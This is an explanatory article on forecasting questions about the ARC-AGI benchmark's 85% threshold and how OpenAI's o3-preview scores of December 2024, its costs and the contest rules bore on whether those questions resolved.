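# Metaculus questions on ARC-AGI and the dispute over OpenAI's o3 score of December 2024

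## The ARC-AGI benchmark, the 85% threshold and the o3 test

ARC-AGI is a collection of grid puzzles for testing artificial intelligence. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published it in 2019, and for five years the best AI systems solved little more than half of its hidden puzzles. In 2024, users of Metaculus and similar forecasting sites estimated when an AI would reach 85%. Two scores for OpenAI's new model o3 came out on 20 December 2024: 75.7% within the benchmark's public cost limit and 87.5% at a cost far above it. One Metaculus question resolved to that day, while a market on the site Manifold with a written cost limit resolved NO for 2024.

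### What a task looks like

Each puzzle, or task, shows a few pairs of grids in which the same unstated rule turns an input grid into an output grid. The solver has to work out the rule from these demonstration pairs and apply it to a new input. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* contains a very small example, in which each digit stands for a colour and 0 is the background. The slash separates the top row from the bottom row.

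| | Input grid | Output grid |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | 1 0 / 0 0 | 1 1 / 1 1 |
| Demonstration 2 | 0 0 / 4 0 | 4 4 / 4 4 |
| Demonstration 3 | 0 0 / 6 0 | 6 6 / 6 6 |
| Test | 0 0 / 0 8 | ? |

In all three demonstrations the single coloured cell spreads over the whole grid, so the answer is 8 8 / 8 8. No demonstration uses the colour 8 or has its coloured cell in the bottom right corner, so copying an earlier output would fail. The solver gets two attempts at each test grid, and an answer counts only if every cell is correct. Real tasks are much harder than this one, with grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and ten possible colours (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025, *ARC Prize 2024*).

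Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system picks up new skills, and he wanted to measure this. A program that has seen a million similar puzzles may be very good at them without being intelligent in this sense. Every ARC task therefore follows a different logic, and a solver needs no language or knowledge of the world beyond a few basic ideas, such as objects and simple counting, that children usually acquire before age four. Two human testers scored 97% and 98% on the hidden set used in the contests. In a study that gave each published evaluation task to ten online workers, 99% of the tasks were solved by at least one of them.

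Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up an organisation, ARC Prize, around the benchmark. The day after it opened its contest, ARC Prize (2024) said that beating the benchmark was necessary but not sufficient for artificial general intelligence (AGI), the broad human-like ability in the benchmark's name.

### The evaluation sets and the two tracks

The original benchmark, now known as ARC-AGI-1 to distinguish it from its successors, has 1,000 tasks. Of these, 400 are easy tasks for training. The other 600 make up three evaluation sets:

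- The public set has 400 tasks, which anyone can download along with the answers.
- The semi-private set has 100 tasks. ARC Prize introduced it in mid-2024 for testing commercial models. It has not published the tasks, but the companies that run the models receive them during a test, so they could leak.
- The private set has 100 tasks, which ARC Prize keeps secret and uses to score entries in the prize contest.

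ARC Prize intended the three sets to be equally hard but later found evidence that they were not. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* lists the program that won the first contest in 2020 with scores of 39% on the public set and 17% on the semi-private set. The same program had scored 20% on the private set. Judging by this one program, the semi-private set seems a reasonable stand-in for the private set, while scores on the public set seem too high. The public score may be higher because developers had tuned their programs to the published tasks or because those tasks were easier.

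The prize track and the public leaderboard also had different rules in 2024. The prize track ran on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests. The leaderboard, ARC-AGI-Pub, ran alongside it for people who wanted to know how commercial models would do.

| | Prize track | Public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Private set | Semi-private set, with the public set as a check |
| Computing | One P100 graphics processor for 12 hours, worth about $10 | Up to $10,000 in running costs |
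| Internet and commercial models | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Prizes | Yes, for open-source entries only | None |

The computing budgets differed by a factor of about a thousand. ARC Prize limited computing on the prize track so strictly because a program with enough computing power can try possible rules until one fits the demonstrations. That would solve the puzzles without showing the efficiency that Chollet had in mind.

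Chollet and colleagues illustrated this worry with a method by Ryan Greenblatt, an engineer at the research organisation Redwood Research. Greenblatt had OpenAI's GPT-4o write thousands of short programs for each task, then revise the promising ones and pick those that reproduced the demonstrations. Chollet and colleagues estimated that this approach could reach 85% if it generated and debugged about 100 million programs per task, which would cost millions of dollars for 100 tasks. They concluded that a score now applies only to a method together with a computing budget.

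### Where the 85% came from

The $600,000 Grand Prize was for the first team to score 85% on the private set under the prize-track rules. ARC Prize at first presented 85% as a human level. Good Judgment Open's *What will be the level of accuracy achieved* (2024), a forecasting question from the week of the launch, quotes ARC Prize as stating that "Humans easily score 85% in ARC".

The evidence for that was thin. In a 2021 study at New York University, online workers attempted forty tasks, and on average about 84% of them got each task right. But these tasks came from the training set, which is easier than the evaluation sets. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell therefore wrote in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* that 84% was probably an overestimate for the harder tasks, and that she was not sure why the organisers had chosen 85%.

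ARC Prize had already withdrawn the comparison, a day after the launch, and admitted that the target was "somewhat arbitrary". The organisers had considered thresholds as high as 95% to 100%. They chose 85% partly because of the existing studies, and partly because it seemed high enough to call the benchmark solved while allowing for some flaws in the tasks. So the threshold has no special significance apart from the prize, but it was still convenient for forecasters because it was public, precise and tied to prize money.

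The organisers also wrote from the start that if someone beat ARC-AGI with a private system, the Grand Prize would stay open until somebody reproduced the work in public.

### Scores before o3

Progress was slow for most of the benchmark's life. The winner of the 2020 contest reached 20% with a brute-force search through combinations of simple grid operations, and no entry based on deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, got above 1%. At the start of 2024 the record on the private set was 33%. Chollet and colleagues saw this as a sign that progress towards general intelligence had stalled, even as language models kept growing.

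The record score rose substantially over five months in the 2024 contest. The MindsAI team scored 55.5% but was ineligible for a prize because it did not release its code. The ARChitects won first place with 53.5%. Both teams used test-time training, in which software briefly retrains a model on the demonstration pairs of each new task before the model answers. Nobody won the Grand Prize.

Commercial models did much worse when testers simply gave them the puzzles. On the semi-private set, GPT-4o scored 5%, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 14%, and OpenAI's o1-preview 18%. Elaborate programs built around such models did better. Two days before the o3 announcement, ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) listed Jeremy Berman first on the public leaderboard with 53.6%. Berman's program had Claude write up to 500 small programs per task and used the best as starting points for new variants.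 The top scores on the two tracks were therefore nearly equal, although one track allowed a thousand times as much computing. Chollet and colleagues took this as a hint that beating the benchmark might not require massive computing power.

The scores of OpenAI's own models had meanwhile been rising during 2024. A list by Knoop in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* gives 5% for GPT-4o, 21% for o1-preview, 32% for o1 at a high setting and about 50% for o1 Pro. The list is not quite consistent, since 21% is o1-preview's result on the easier public set. Still, it makes o3's result look less sudden. At its cheaper setting, o3 scored some 70 points above GPT-4o but about 26 above o1 Pro.

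### The test of 20 December 2024

o3 is a reasoning model, which means that it writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it gives an answer. It could not enter the prize track. As Mitchell noted in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, the model was available only through OpenAI's servers, and the contest machines had no internet connection. ARC Prize used the semi-private and public sets instead and, at OpenAI's direction, tested two levels of computing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) has the results:

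| Set | Tasks | Run | Samples per task | Tokens in total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private | 100 | Low-compute | 6 | 33.5 million | 75.7% |
| Semi-private | 100 | High-compute | 1,024 | 5.7 billion | 87.5% |
| Public | 400 | Low-compute | 6 | 111 million | 82.8% |
| Public | 400 | High-compute | 1,024 | 9.5 billion | 91.5% |

A sample is one pass by the model through a task, and tokens are the fragments of text it processes. On the semi-private set, both runs averaged roughly 56,000 tokens per sample, so the high-compute run consisted of many more passes of about the same length. It used about 172 times as much computing and took about 14 minutes per task, compared with a little over one minute for the low-compute run.

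The label "o3 (low)" can refer to either the 75.7% or the 87.5% score. ARC Prize's original table labels the runs by efficiency, so the run with 6 samples is "high" and the run with 1,024 samples, which needed more computing, is "low". Knoop's list uses the opposite labels, and its "o3 tuned low" is the run with little computing and a score of 76%. ARC Prize later changed its labels to "low compute" and "high compute".

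The 85% mark lies between the two semi-private scores. The low-compute run met the $10,000 limit, and ARC Prize gave it first place on the public leaderboard. The high-compute run cost hundreds of thousands of dollars at retail prices and did not qualify. It cleared 85% by a fairly small margin. With 100 tasks, the standard error of a score near 87% is about three percentage points, so a different hundred tasks of the same difficulty could easily have produced a score just below 85%.

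ARC Prize nevertheless called the result a breakthrough and wrote that "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3". Chollet did not consider o3 AGI because it still failed some very easy tasks. ARC Prize's benchmark page, *ARC-AGI-1*, now describes the two runs together as the first effective solution of the challenge in more than five years.

OpenAI never released the model tested in December 2024, now called o3-preview, in that form. When it released o3 in April 2025, it confirmed that this was a different model, which had not been trained directly on ARC tasks and had less compute available. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released version scored 41% on the semi-private set at its low setting and 53% at medium.

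The Grand Prize stayed open for another two years and moved to ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor in the same format. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% on the ARC-AGI-2 private set in December 2026. The prize went to Yi-Chia Chen, whose system scored 91.25% without internet access, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

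### How a Metaculus date question works

When a Metaculus question asks for a date, each forecaster draws a curve over the possible dates, higher where the event seems more likely. The higher the curve is at the correct date, the better the forecaster scores. Metaculus combines the forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones, into a "community prediction", which the question page shows as a median and two quartiles. If the lower quartile is 2027, the median 2030 and the upper quartile 2036, the community prediction gives a 25% chance that the event happens before the 2027 date, a 50% chance that it happens before the 2030 date, and a 25% chance that it happens after the 2036 date or never.

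The resolution criteria, the written rules on the question page, determine what counts as the event. Metaculus describes them as "akin to a legal contract", and they take precedence over the title's background text. Normally only the site's administrators can resolve a question. They choose the date on which the criteria were met, which may be well before the date of their decision. In some smaller sections of the site run by volunteers, curators can resolve questions themselves, as *Metaculus's Minitaculus Experiments* explains.

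If a question has no proper answer, administrators can resolve it as Ambiguous when the facts are unclear, or annul it when the facts are clear but the wording does not cover them. Forecasters neither gain nor lose points in either case. ARC Prize had measured o3's scores itself, so any difficulty was likely to be in deciding whether a question's wording required 85% on any evaluation set at any price, or 85% under the rules of one of the two tracks.

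## The forecasting questions and how they were resolved

At least four questions about the 85% mark opened on Metaculus and Manifold in 2024. The two on Metaculus had nearly the same title, but one resolved to the day of the o3 announcement and the other was still open eleven months later. The two on Manifold specified which puzzles and systems counted, and o3 met neither question's rules in 2024.

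### The Metaculus question that resolved to 20 December

The older Metaculus question, number 26513, opened on 24 July 2024 in the Arb community, a separate area of the site. Forecasters estimated by what year an AI would "achieve at least 85% on Francois Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus", the original name of ARC-AGI.

Only four people answered Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%*. Their combined median was 8 July 2026, with quartiles of 27 June 2025 and 5 March 2028. They had almost no doubt that an AI would reach 85% eventually, putting only 0.1% on any date after the end of 2199, when the question was due to close.

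The question resolved to 20 December 2024, the day ARC Prize published o3's results and about six months before the lower quartile. Both low-compute runs scored below 85%, so whoever resolved the question must have accepted at least one high-compute run.

Metaculus gave the community forecast a baseline score of 0.4, barely above the zero a forecaster would get for treating all dates as equally likely. This probably does not mean the forecast was poor, because Metaculus averages a score over the whole period a question was scheduled to stay open. This question was scheduled to stay open for about 175 years and resolved after five months.

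A bigger problem is that only four people made forecasts. One more forecast could have moved the median by months, so it would be misleading to treat 8 July 2026 as the view of Metaculus users in general. Another ARC question from that autumn, Metaculus' *Will conventional pre-LLM GOFAI* (2024), had only eight forecasters. They gave a 58% chance that older techniques such as tree search and symbolic logic would be part of the top-ranked program in the 2024 contest, and the question resolved No. The following year, 124 people forecast the top score on the contest's public leaderboard in Metaculus' *What will be the highest score for the "ARC Prize 2025" competition* (2025).

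### The Metaculus question that stayed open

Question 28665 opened on 1 October 2024 and was due to close at the start of 2030. Forecasters had to estimate when an AI system would reach "a score of at least 85% on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) benchmark". The title, like that of the July question, leaves out the evaluation set, the computing budget and whether the system had to be open-source.

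On 3 January 2025, two weeks after the o3 announcement, Metaculus' *When will an AI system achieve a score of at least 85%* (2024) had 11 forecasters. Their median was 13 July 2025, with quartiles of 5 February 2025 and 2 February 2026. If Metaculus had later decided that o3 counted, it would normally have set the answer to 20 December 2024. But the forecasters gave only a 25% chance to the entire period before 5 February 2025, which includes that day, so as a group they seem to have thought it unlikely that the question would resolve the same way as the July one. Some of them may have forecast before the announcement and never updated, which would have made the combined forecast later than it should have been.

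In November 2025 the question was still open, with 19 forecasters, and the estimate had moved later, to 18 June 2026. That was about seven months away, similar to the gap of just over six months in January. The new estimate was also within three weeks of the median that the four forecasters on the July question had given before o3 was announced.

The archived copies of the page do not include the resolution criteria, the 11 comments, the forecast from before o3, or any status after November 2025, so it is unclear why the question stayed open.

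### The market on the Grand Prize

Unlike Metaculus users, Manifold users buy and sell YES and NO shares with a play currency called mana, and the price of a YES share serves as the probability. A trader who thinks an event is more likely than the price implies can buy YES and profit if it happens. The person who creates a market writes its rules, and traders often ask in the comments how those rules would apply to a particular case.

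Jacob Pfau's Manifold market, *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?*, was about the prize track. A YES resolution required a score of at least 85% on the private set by the end of 2025. On 16 December 2024, four days before the o3 announcement, the market had 202 traders, far more people than had forecast on either Metaculus question, and its price implied a 49% chance that the prize would be claimed.

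The traders' reasons varied in quality. One trader asked another to explain an optimistic forecast when the best score was only about 30%. The other admitted that it was "Vibes based for the most part", but added that the tasks seemed easy, that companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI, and that beating the benchmark would bring prestige. A third trader, who bought at 54%, cited a new paper on test-time training. Its best system had scored 61.9% on the public set, matching the average human score reported in the paper. This was stronger evidence, although the market was about the private set, where scores had often been lower.

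Pfau specified that the market's bar would stay at 85% even if the organisers changed the requirements for the Grand Prize in 2025. A trader asked in the comments whether the market meant "by 2025" or "in 2025", since it was unclear how the market would resolve if somebody won the prize in 2024, and Pfau corrected the wording.

The organisers changed the requirements for the 2025 contest, offering the Grand Prize for 85% on the private set of ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor. Even before the o3 announcement, one trader had complained that a switch to harder puzzles would be unfair to people who had put a lot of work into the old ones. Under Pfau's rule, the market still depended on a score on the original puzzles, which teams competing in 2025 no longer received.

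The probability fell during the year. A market that appears to be Pfau's, now with "(v1, 2024 dataset)" in its title, was at 20% in one archived copy of Manifold's *Before what year will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed?* and at 7% in a later one. The archived pages don't show how it resolved, but the answer was almost certainly NO, since ARC Prize reported after the 2025 contest that the Grand Prize was still unclaimed.

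o3 could not have settled this market whatever it scored, because the prize track excluded commercial models. Another trader had already pointed out this restriction in the comments, though with the caveat that a team might train an open model on the outputs of a closed one.

A market on the year the Grand Prize would be claimed had only 28 traders, who gave a 46% chance to 2025 or 2026 and 53% to 2027 through 2029. During 2025, traders in separate markets put the chance that somebody would claim it by the end of 2026 at roughly one in three.

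### The market with a cost limit

Ryan Greenblatt had the highest score in the first table of ARC Prize's public leaderboard, with 42% on the public set and 43% on the semi-private set. In the comments on Pfau's market, Greenblatt announced a version that would allow closed-source language models.

Manifold's *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set* had four deadlines: the first day of 2025, 2026, 2028 and 2030. Traders could bet on each one separately. Greenblatt's rules were more detailed than Pfau's:

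- A result counted from the day on which somebody first reported it, even if the system was not yet available to the public and ARC Prize could only check it much later.
- The cost of running the system had to be "roughly in line with" the leaderboard's limit of $10,000.
- Greenblatt would exclude a system if its score on the semi-private set suggested that it was heavily overfitted, meaning that its developers had tuned it too closely to the published puzzles.
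- A score of 85% on the prize track would normally count as well, even if nobody submitted the program to the public leaderboard.

Greenblatt wrote that it was unclear how the second rule applied to private models "with no known API price", meaning models whose developer had not announced what outside users would pay. o3 was such a model, and ARC Prize left the cost of the high-compute version out of the results because OpenAI had not yet set a price for it.

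The gap made little difference. ARC Prize did give a cost for the low-compute run on the 400 public tasks, and at $6,677 it was well within the limit, but the score of 82.8% was about nine tasks short of 85%. The high-compute run scored 91.5% but used about 86 times as many tokens. At the same price per token, it would have cost more than half a million dollars, over fifty times the limit. Even with a generous reading of "roughly", this run would have qualified only if OpenAI had charged an implausibly low price.

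The rule on overfitting would probably not have excluded o3. It scored four to seven points higher on the public set than on the semi-private set, a much smaller gap than the 2020 contest winner's. The cost limit was therefore the main obstacle to a YES for 2024.

One trader, who had sold 477 mana of YES shares for 2024, was impressed that the cheaper run had come so close and regretted "trading too fast before reading the fine print". About three months later, another trader suggested to Greenblatt that the market should resolve NO because o3, although it had passed 85%, "was well above the cost constraints". The 2024 option resolved NO.

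After that, traders remained confident that a cheaper system would soon succeed. They put the chance that one would reach a score of 85% before the start of 2026 at 91%, and later in the year they lowered it to 82%. For 2028 and 2030, they put the chances at 92% and 95%.

Some later question writers left cost out. Manifold's *Will the ARC Prize Foundation succeed at making a new benchmark* opened after the o3 announcement and was about whether a new test could be easy for humans but hard for the best AIs. It could resolve YES only if the best AI result in the first three months was less than half the human-level target. An update to the rules clarified that limits on computing costs would not matter.

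### The four questions compared

The table shows the forecasts and what each question required. The prices for Greenblatt's market are from 2025, so they already reflect o3, while the forecast for the July Metaculus question and the 49% for Pfau's market do not.

| Question | Opened | What had to reach 85% | People | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus 26513 | 24 July 2024 | An AI, on the "Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus" | 4 | Median 8 July 2026 | Resolved to 20 December 2024 |
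| Metaculus 28665 | 1 October 2024 | An AI system, on the "ARC benchmark" | 11 in January 2025, 19 in November | Median 13 July 2025, then 18 June 2026 | Still open in November 2025 |
| Pfau, Manifold | 2024 | An entry for the Grand Prize, on the private set | 202 | 49% for the end of 2025 | Almost certainly NO |
| Greenblatt, Manifold | 2024 | Any system, on the public set, for roughly $10,000 or less | 65 | 91%, then 82%, for the end of 2025 | NO for 2024 |

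The Metaculus questions had few forecasters, and their forecasts date from different times, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference between them is due to wording. The Manifold markets allow a better comparison because both had a deadline at the end of 2025 and one copy of the page for Greenblatt's market lists both prices. For that deadline, Greenblatt's market stood at 82% and the Grand Prize market at 12%.

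Both markets had a threshold of 85% on the original benchmark. The 70-point gap probably came mostly from the prize track's stricter rules and the contest's move to a harder set in 2025. The titles of the two Metaculus questions are broad enough to fit either achievement.

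## Whether the 87.5% score should have counted

### The case for counting it

The titles of the two Metaculus questions require only a score of at least 85% on the benchmark, and o3-preview scored 87.5%. ARC Prize ran the test itself on tasks it had never published, so the score does not depend on OpenAI's own report. In April 2025, ARC Prize wrote that it had verified both semi-private scores as state of the art.

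ARC Prize also wrote in its test report that the scores "aren't just the result of applying brute force compute" and that more computing would not have taken GPT-4 to the same level. The low-compute run supports this, since six samples per task were enough for 75.7%, 22 points above the previous leader on the public leaderboard. Even the high-compute run was small compared with a true brute-force search. It used about 57 million tokens per task, whereas Chollet and colleagues had estimated that Greenblatt's method would need about 100 million whole programs per task to reach 85%.

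Later publications treat the score as real. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) credits o3-preview with "surpassing the nominal human baseline for the first time". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) gives o3-preview's 87% as the earlier record that its new model beat.

### The case against

The 85% mark was originally a condition for winning a prize with a strict computing budget. When ARC Prize opened the public leaderboard in June 2024, it wrote that solving the benchmark by brute force "wouldn't even be that expensive" for somebody with a datacenter.

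Two weeks before the o3 test, Chollet and colleagues had tied every score to a compute budget and estimated that existing program search could reach 85% for millions of dollars. If they were right and cost does not matter, 85% was already achievable before o3, but nobody had paid for it. This is a good argument against using the date of the o3 test to mark a new ability. It is weaker as an argument about how to resolve the questions, because the estimate was extrapolated from a system that scored 43%, and the questions were about a score that an AI had actually achieved.

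*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (January 2025) raises a broader objection. It argues that o3 did well through "massive trialling" of possible solutions, which works for grid puzzles but not for most problems in the physical world, where nobody can test thousands of answers in advance. This argument relies partly on Chollet's description of o3 as a search through many lines of reasoning, which he presented as speculation because OpenAI had not explained how the model worked.

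The objection does not fit the low-compute run well, because six samples are hardly massive trialling. But that run fell nine points short of 85%. The 12 extra points that took o3-preview past that threshold came from using 170 times as many tokens, so the computing budget determined whether it passed.

### What the runs cost

Cost matters more for ARC-AGI than for most benchmarks because Chollet designed it to measure efficiency. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per task. It now estimates that the high-compute run cost $4,560 per task, about 900 times as much.

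OpenAI never set a price for o3-preview, so ARC Prize had to estimate one and has changed its estimate twice. It multiplies the number of tokens by a retail price, and the result may be very different from what OpenAI spent on running the model. The table shows the total at each price. Some of the totals are ARC Prize's own, and the others follow from its token counts.

| Estimate | Price per million tokens | Semi-private, low-compute | Semi-private, high-compute | Public, low-compute |
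|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About $60 | $2,012 | About $346,000 | $6,677 |
| March 2025, using the price of o1-pro | About $600 | About $20,000 | About $3.4 million | About $66,800 |
| December 2025, using the price of o3-pro | $80 | $2,680 | $456,000 | $8,880 |

The current cost estimate is based on a price of $80 per million tokens. The low-compute run on the semi-private set used 33.5 million tokens, which comes to $2,680, and the high-compute run used 5.7 billion, which comes to $456,000.

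The $346,000 in the table for December 2024 is the low-compute cost multiplied by 172, which ARC Prize gave as the ratio of computing used in the high-compute run to that in the low-compute run. In March 2025, ARC Prize began basing its estimate on the price of o1-pro, OpenAI's most expensive model, which it considered a reasonable proxy, according to Gülen's *OpenAI's o3 costs way way more than you think* (2025). The estimate for the high-compute run rose about tenfold, from roughly $3,400 per puzzle to as much as $30,000, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle*.

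Chollet and colleagues give different figures again, with a cost of $200 per task for the low-compute run and $20,000 for the high-compute run. The $200 figure matches the o1-pro price, but $20,000 seems too low because the high-compute run used 172 times as much compute, and 172 times $200 is $34,400.

ARC Prize's current table lists the low-compute run on the public set at $66,772, which is almost certainly a mistake, because 111 million tokens at $80 per million cost $8,880. The other three totals match the $80 price. Since $66,772 is ten times the original $6,677, ARC Prize probably forgot to update this row when it stopped using the o1-pro price.

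Under all of these revisions, the high-compute run still far exceeds the $10,000 limit. It would have met the limit only at a price of about $1.75 per million tokens, one thirty-fourth of the lowest estimate. The low-compute run cost about $20,000 at the o1-pro price, twice the limit, so for most of 2025 ARC Prize's own estimate implied that o3-preview should not have been on the public leaderboard at all. A note on the leaderboard that spring, which Sherwood News quoted, mentioned only the high-compute run as missing.

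It also matters which tasks the $10,000 limit covered. ARC Prize announced the limit in 2024 for a leaderboard that scored programs on the 400 public tasks and checked them on the 100 semi-private ones, but it did not specify whether the limit applied to the combined cost. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* now applies the limit to each run on the semi-private set. At the original price, the low-compute run cost $8,689 on the two sets together, which was within the limit either way. At the current price, it is within the limit on either set alone, but the two together cost $11,560. The difference affects only o3-preview's place on the leaderboard, because the low-compute run scored below 85% on both sets.

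### The evaluation set

The Grand Prize required 85% on the private set, and o3-preview ran only on the other two. This probably made little difference to its score, because neither the private nor the semi-private set was consistently easier. The winner of the 2020 contest scored three points higher on the private set than on the semi-private set, while the ARChitects scored 56% on the semi-private set, 2.5 points higher than on the private set.

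The private set was also an imperfect test. Chollet and colleagues point out that contestants had received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 tasks since 2020. Each score could reveal a little about the hidden tasks, so teams could gradually tune their programs to those tasks without seeing them.

ARC Prize had already sent the semi-private tasks to OpenAI's servers when it tested GPT-4o and o1-preview, so OpenAI could in principle have kept them. But if the company had trained o3-preview on them, the model would hardly have needed 1,024 samples per task to reach 87.5%. The gap between o3-preview's public and semi-private scores was also within the 10 points that ARC Prize accepts as a sign that a system is not overfitted.

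### The unreleased model

Nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the test, because the company never released o3-preview. The released o3 might have done slightly better than its 53% at the medium setting, since it returned no answer for seven of the 100 tasks and ARC Prize marked those as wrong. At the high setting, the model answered only 37 tasks and got 82% of them right. ARC Prize warned against using that figure, since the tasks the model finished first tended to be easier.

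The released model had less computing available and could take images as input, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. Its lower score therefore casts little doubt on the December result, but it means that customers could not buy the performance ARC Prize had measured. The December result is the relevant one for a question about when an AI will first achieve something, although a question about when people will be able to use such an AI would have a later answer.

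### Training on ARC tasks

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training set, which is about 300 of the 400 easy tasks. In April 2025 ARC Prize described this more loosely as 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset". Taken literally, that would mean 750 tasks, including hundreds from the evaluation sets, so the more specific statement from December is probably correct.

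Training on these tasks was legitimate, because ARC Prize provides them so that developers can teach a system the puzzles' format and basic ideas. Contest teams went much further. According to Chollet and colleagues, MindsAI trained its model on the public evaluation set and artificial puzzles, and other researchers released 400,000 more ARC-like tasks for training.

Training on ARC tasks makes it harder to compare o3-preview with earlier commercial models. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training and did not know how much it had contributed to the score. The released o3 was not directly trained on ARC tasks, but it also used less compute, so its lower score does not show how much the training helped.

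A rule against any exposure to ARC tasks would also have been difficult to apply to later models. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in 2025, the model referred to digits in the puzzles by the benchmark's colours, such as green for 3, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that the model had learned from ARC data but could not tell whether Google had intended it to.

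### The small margin

o3-preview cleared the threshold by 2.5 points, less than one standard error. A system that would solve exactly 85% of such tasks in the long run would still score 87.5% or higher about a quarter of the time. The semi-private result alone is therefore weak evidence that o3-preview's underlying success rate was above 85%.

On the 400 public tasks, o3 scored 91.5% with a standard error of 1.4 points, which is well above 85%, but those tasks are easier. In any case, the questions were about a score, not an underlying rate, and ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run without averaging. A score above the threshold therefore counts even if another run might fall below it.

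### The date under each reading

Cost, public release and the prize rules are the conditions that change the date.

| What the question requires | First result of at least 85% | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Any AI system, at any cost | o3-preview, 87.5% | 20 December 2024 |
| Less than $10,000, provisional results allowed | Gemini 3 Deep Think Preview, 87.5% | 18 November 2025 |
| Less than $10,000, verified results only | GPT-5.2 Pro, 90.5% | 11 December 2025 |
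| A publicly released model | GPT-5.2 Pro, 90.5% | 11 December 2025 |
| Full prize rules, original puzzles | None | Never |
| Full prize rules, ARC-AGI-2 accepted instead | Yi-Chia Chen's system, 91.25% | December 2026 |

Several cheap systems came fairly close to 87.5% during 2025. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists a new program by Jeremy Berman that reached 79.6% for $8.42 per task, and one by Pang that reached 77.1% for an estimated $2.56.

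Gemini 3 Deep Think Preview seems to have been the first model to score above 85% for less than $10,000. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) reports that it scored 87.5%, the same as o3-preview, at a cost of "presumably" $44.26 per task, or $4,426 for the semi-private set. At that price the 400 public tasks would have cost about $17,700, so the result qualifies only if the $10,000 limit applies to the semi-private set alone.

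Deep Think's score was also provisional. The notes on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describe "preview" results as unofficial and costs based on Gemini 3 Pro's price as provisional. The model was to be retested after its release. In early December 2025, ARC Prize still named Claude Opus 4.5 the top verified commercial model on ARC-AGI-2, with 37.6%, even though Deep Think had scored 45.1%.

GPT-5.2 is a safer choice. OpenAI released it on 11 December 2025 with verified scores of 86.2% for the Thinking version and 90.5% for Pro, and developers could use both that day. OpenAI said Pro cost about 1/390 as much as o3-preview. ARC Prize's estimate for o3-preview was $4,560 per task, which puts Pro at about $12 per task, or only about $6,000 for all 500 public and semi-private tasks. The ratio depends heavily on the price revision that ARC Prize had made the day before, since with the o1-pro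 price, GPT-5.2 Pro would have looked nearly 3,000 times cheaper.

Nobody can now meet the full prize rules on the original puzzles, because the contest moved to ARC-AGI-2 in 2025. The best single entry had reached 55.5%. In December 2024, ARC Prize reported that a large ensemble of low-compute contest entries could score 81% on the private set. A single entry could not have run them all within the budget, but the result suggests that one might soon have solved the original puzzles under the contest rules.

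If a question's title sets no conditions, 20 December 2024 is the most natural date, and the July Metaculus question resolved accordingly. The October question was still open in November 2025, which would fit any of the stricter readings in the table.

### How later questions handled these points

Questions about the contest could avoid most of these problems by relying on its official results. Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 prize winning score >=50% in 2025* depended on the score of the entry that won the top prize. Commercial models could not win that prize, and when news about one came up in the comments, a trader asked what such models had to do with the market. The market resolved NO. Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2026* could resolve YES only if ARC Prize announced and awarded at least part of the money. Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will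 perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* specified which leaderboard column to use, what would happen if the organisers disqualified an entry, and that the lower cost per task would break a tie.

Questions about AI in general were harder to write. The Manifold market on whether ARC Prize could make a new benchmark ignored computing costs. It originally compared the best AI's score with a "human-level target" that nobody had defined. An update set the target at 60%, which meant the best AI had to score below 30% for the benchmark to count as hard.

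Traders disputed what counted as a "model" in Manifold's *Will any AI model score above 90% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. In February 2026, about five weeks before the deadline, the startup Confluence Labs reported 97.9% on the public set with a program built around Gemini. The person interpreting the rules then said that a model could use general-purpose software such as Claude Code, but not software built specifically for ARC-AGI. One trader objected that "you really changed the question in your updates". Another argued that the distinction made little sense because Claude Code also runs several copies of a model in parallel. The person who made the ruling conceded that other interpretations were reasonable and offered to compensate the first trader for any loss.

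The scoring rules behind an official leaderboard can also change. Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3*, about the interactive third version of the benchmark, counts only scores on ARC Prize's verified leaderboard. In April 2026 ARC Prize made the scoring slightly more generous by comparing AI systems with the median human player instead of the second-best one and raising the maximum score for each level. The market's creator was annoyed and would have preferred to keep the original rules, but ARC Prize did not publish the data needed to calculate scores under them. The market therefore switched to the new rules, which raised scores by about half a percentage point.

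Cost became an issue again later that year. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% for $26,000 with the standard test software and 99.9% for $19,000 with software that let it carry its earlier reasoning forward. Both runs exceeded the $10,000 limit in the leaderboard's notes. A question with an 85% threshold would have resolved differently depending on the software.

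## Whether forecasters underestimated AI progress

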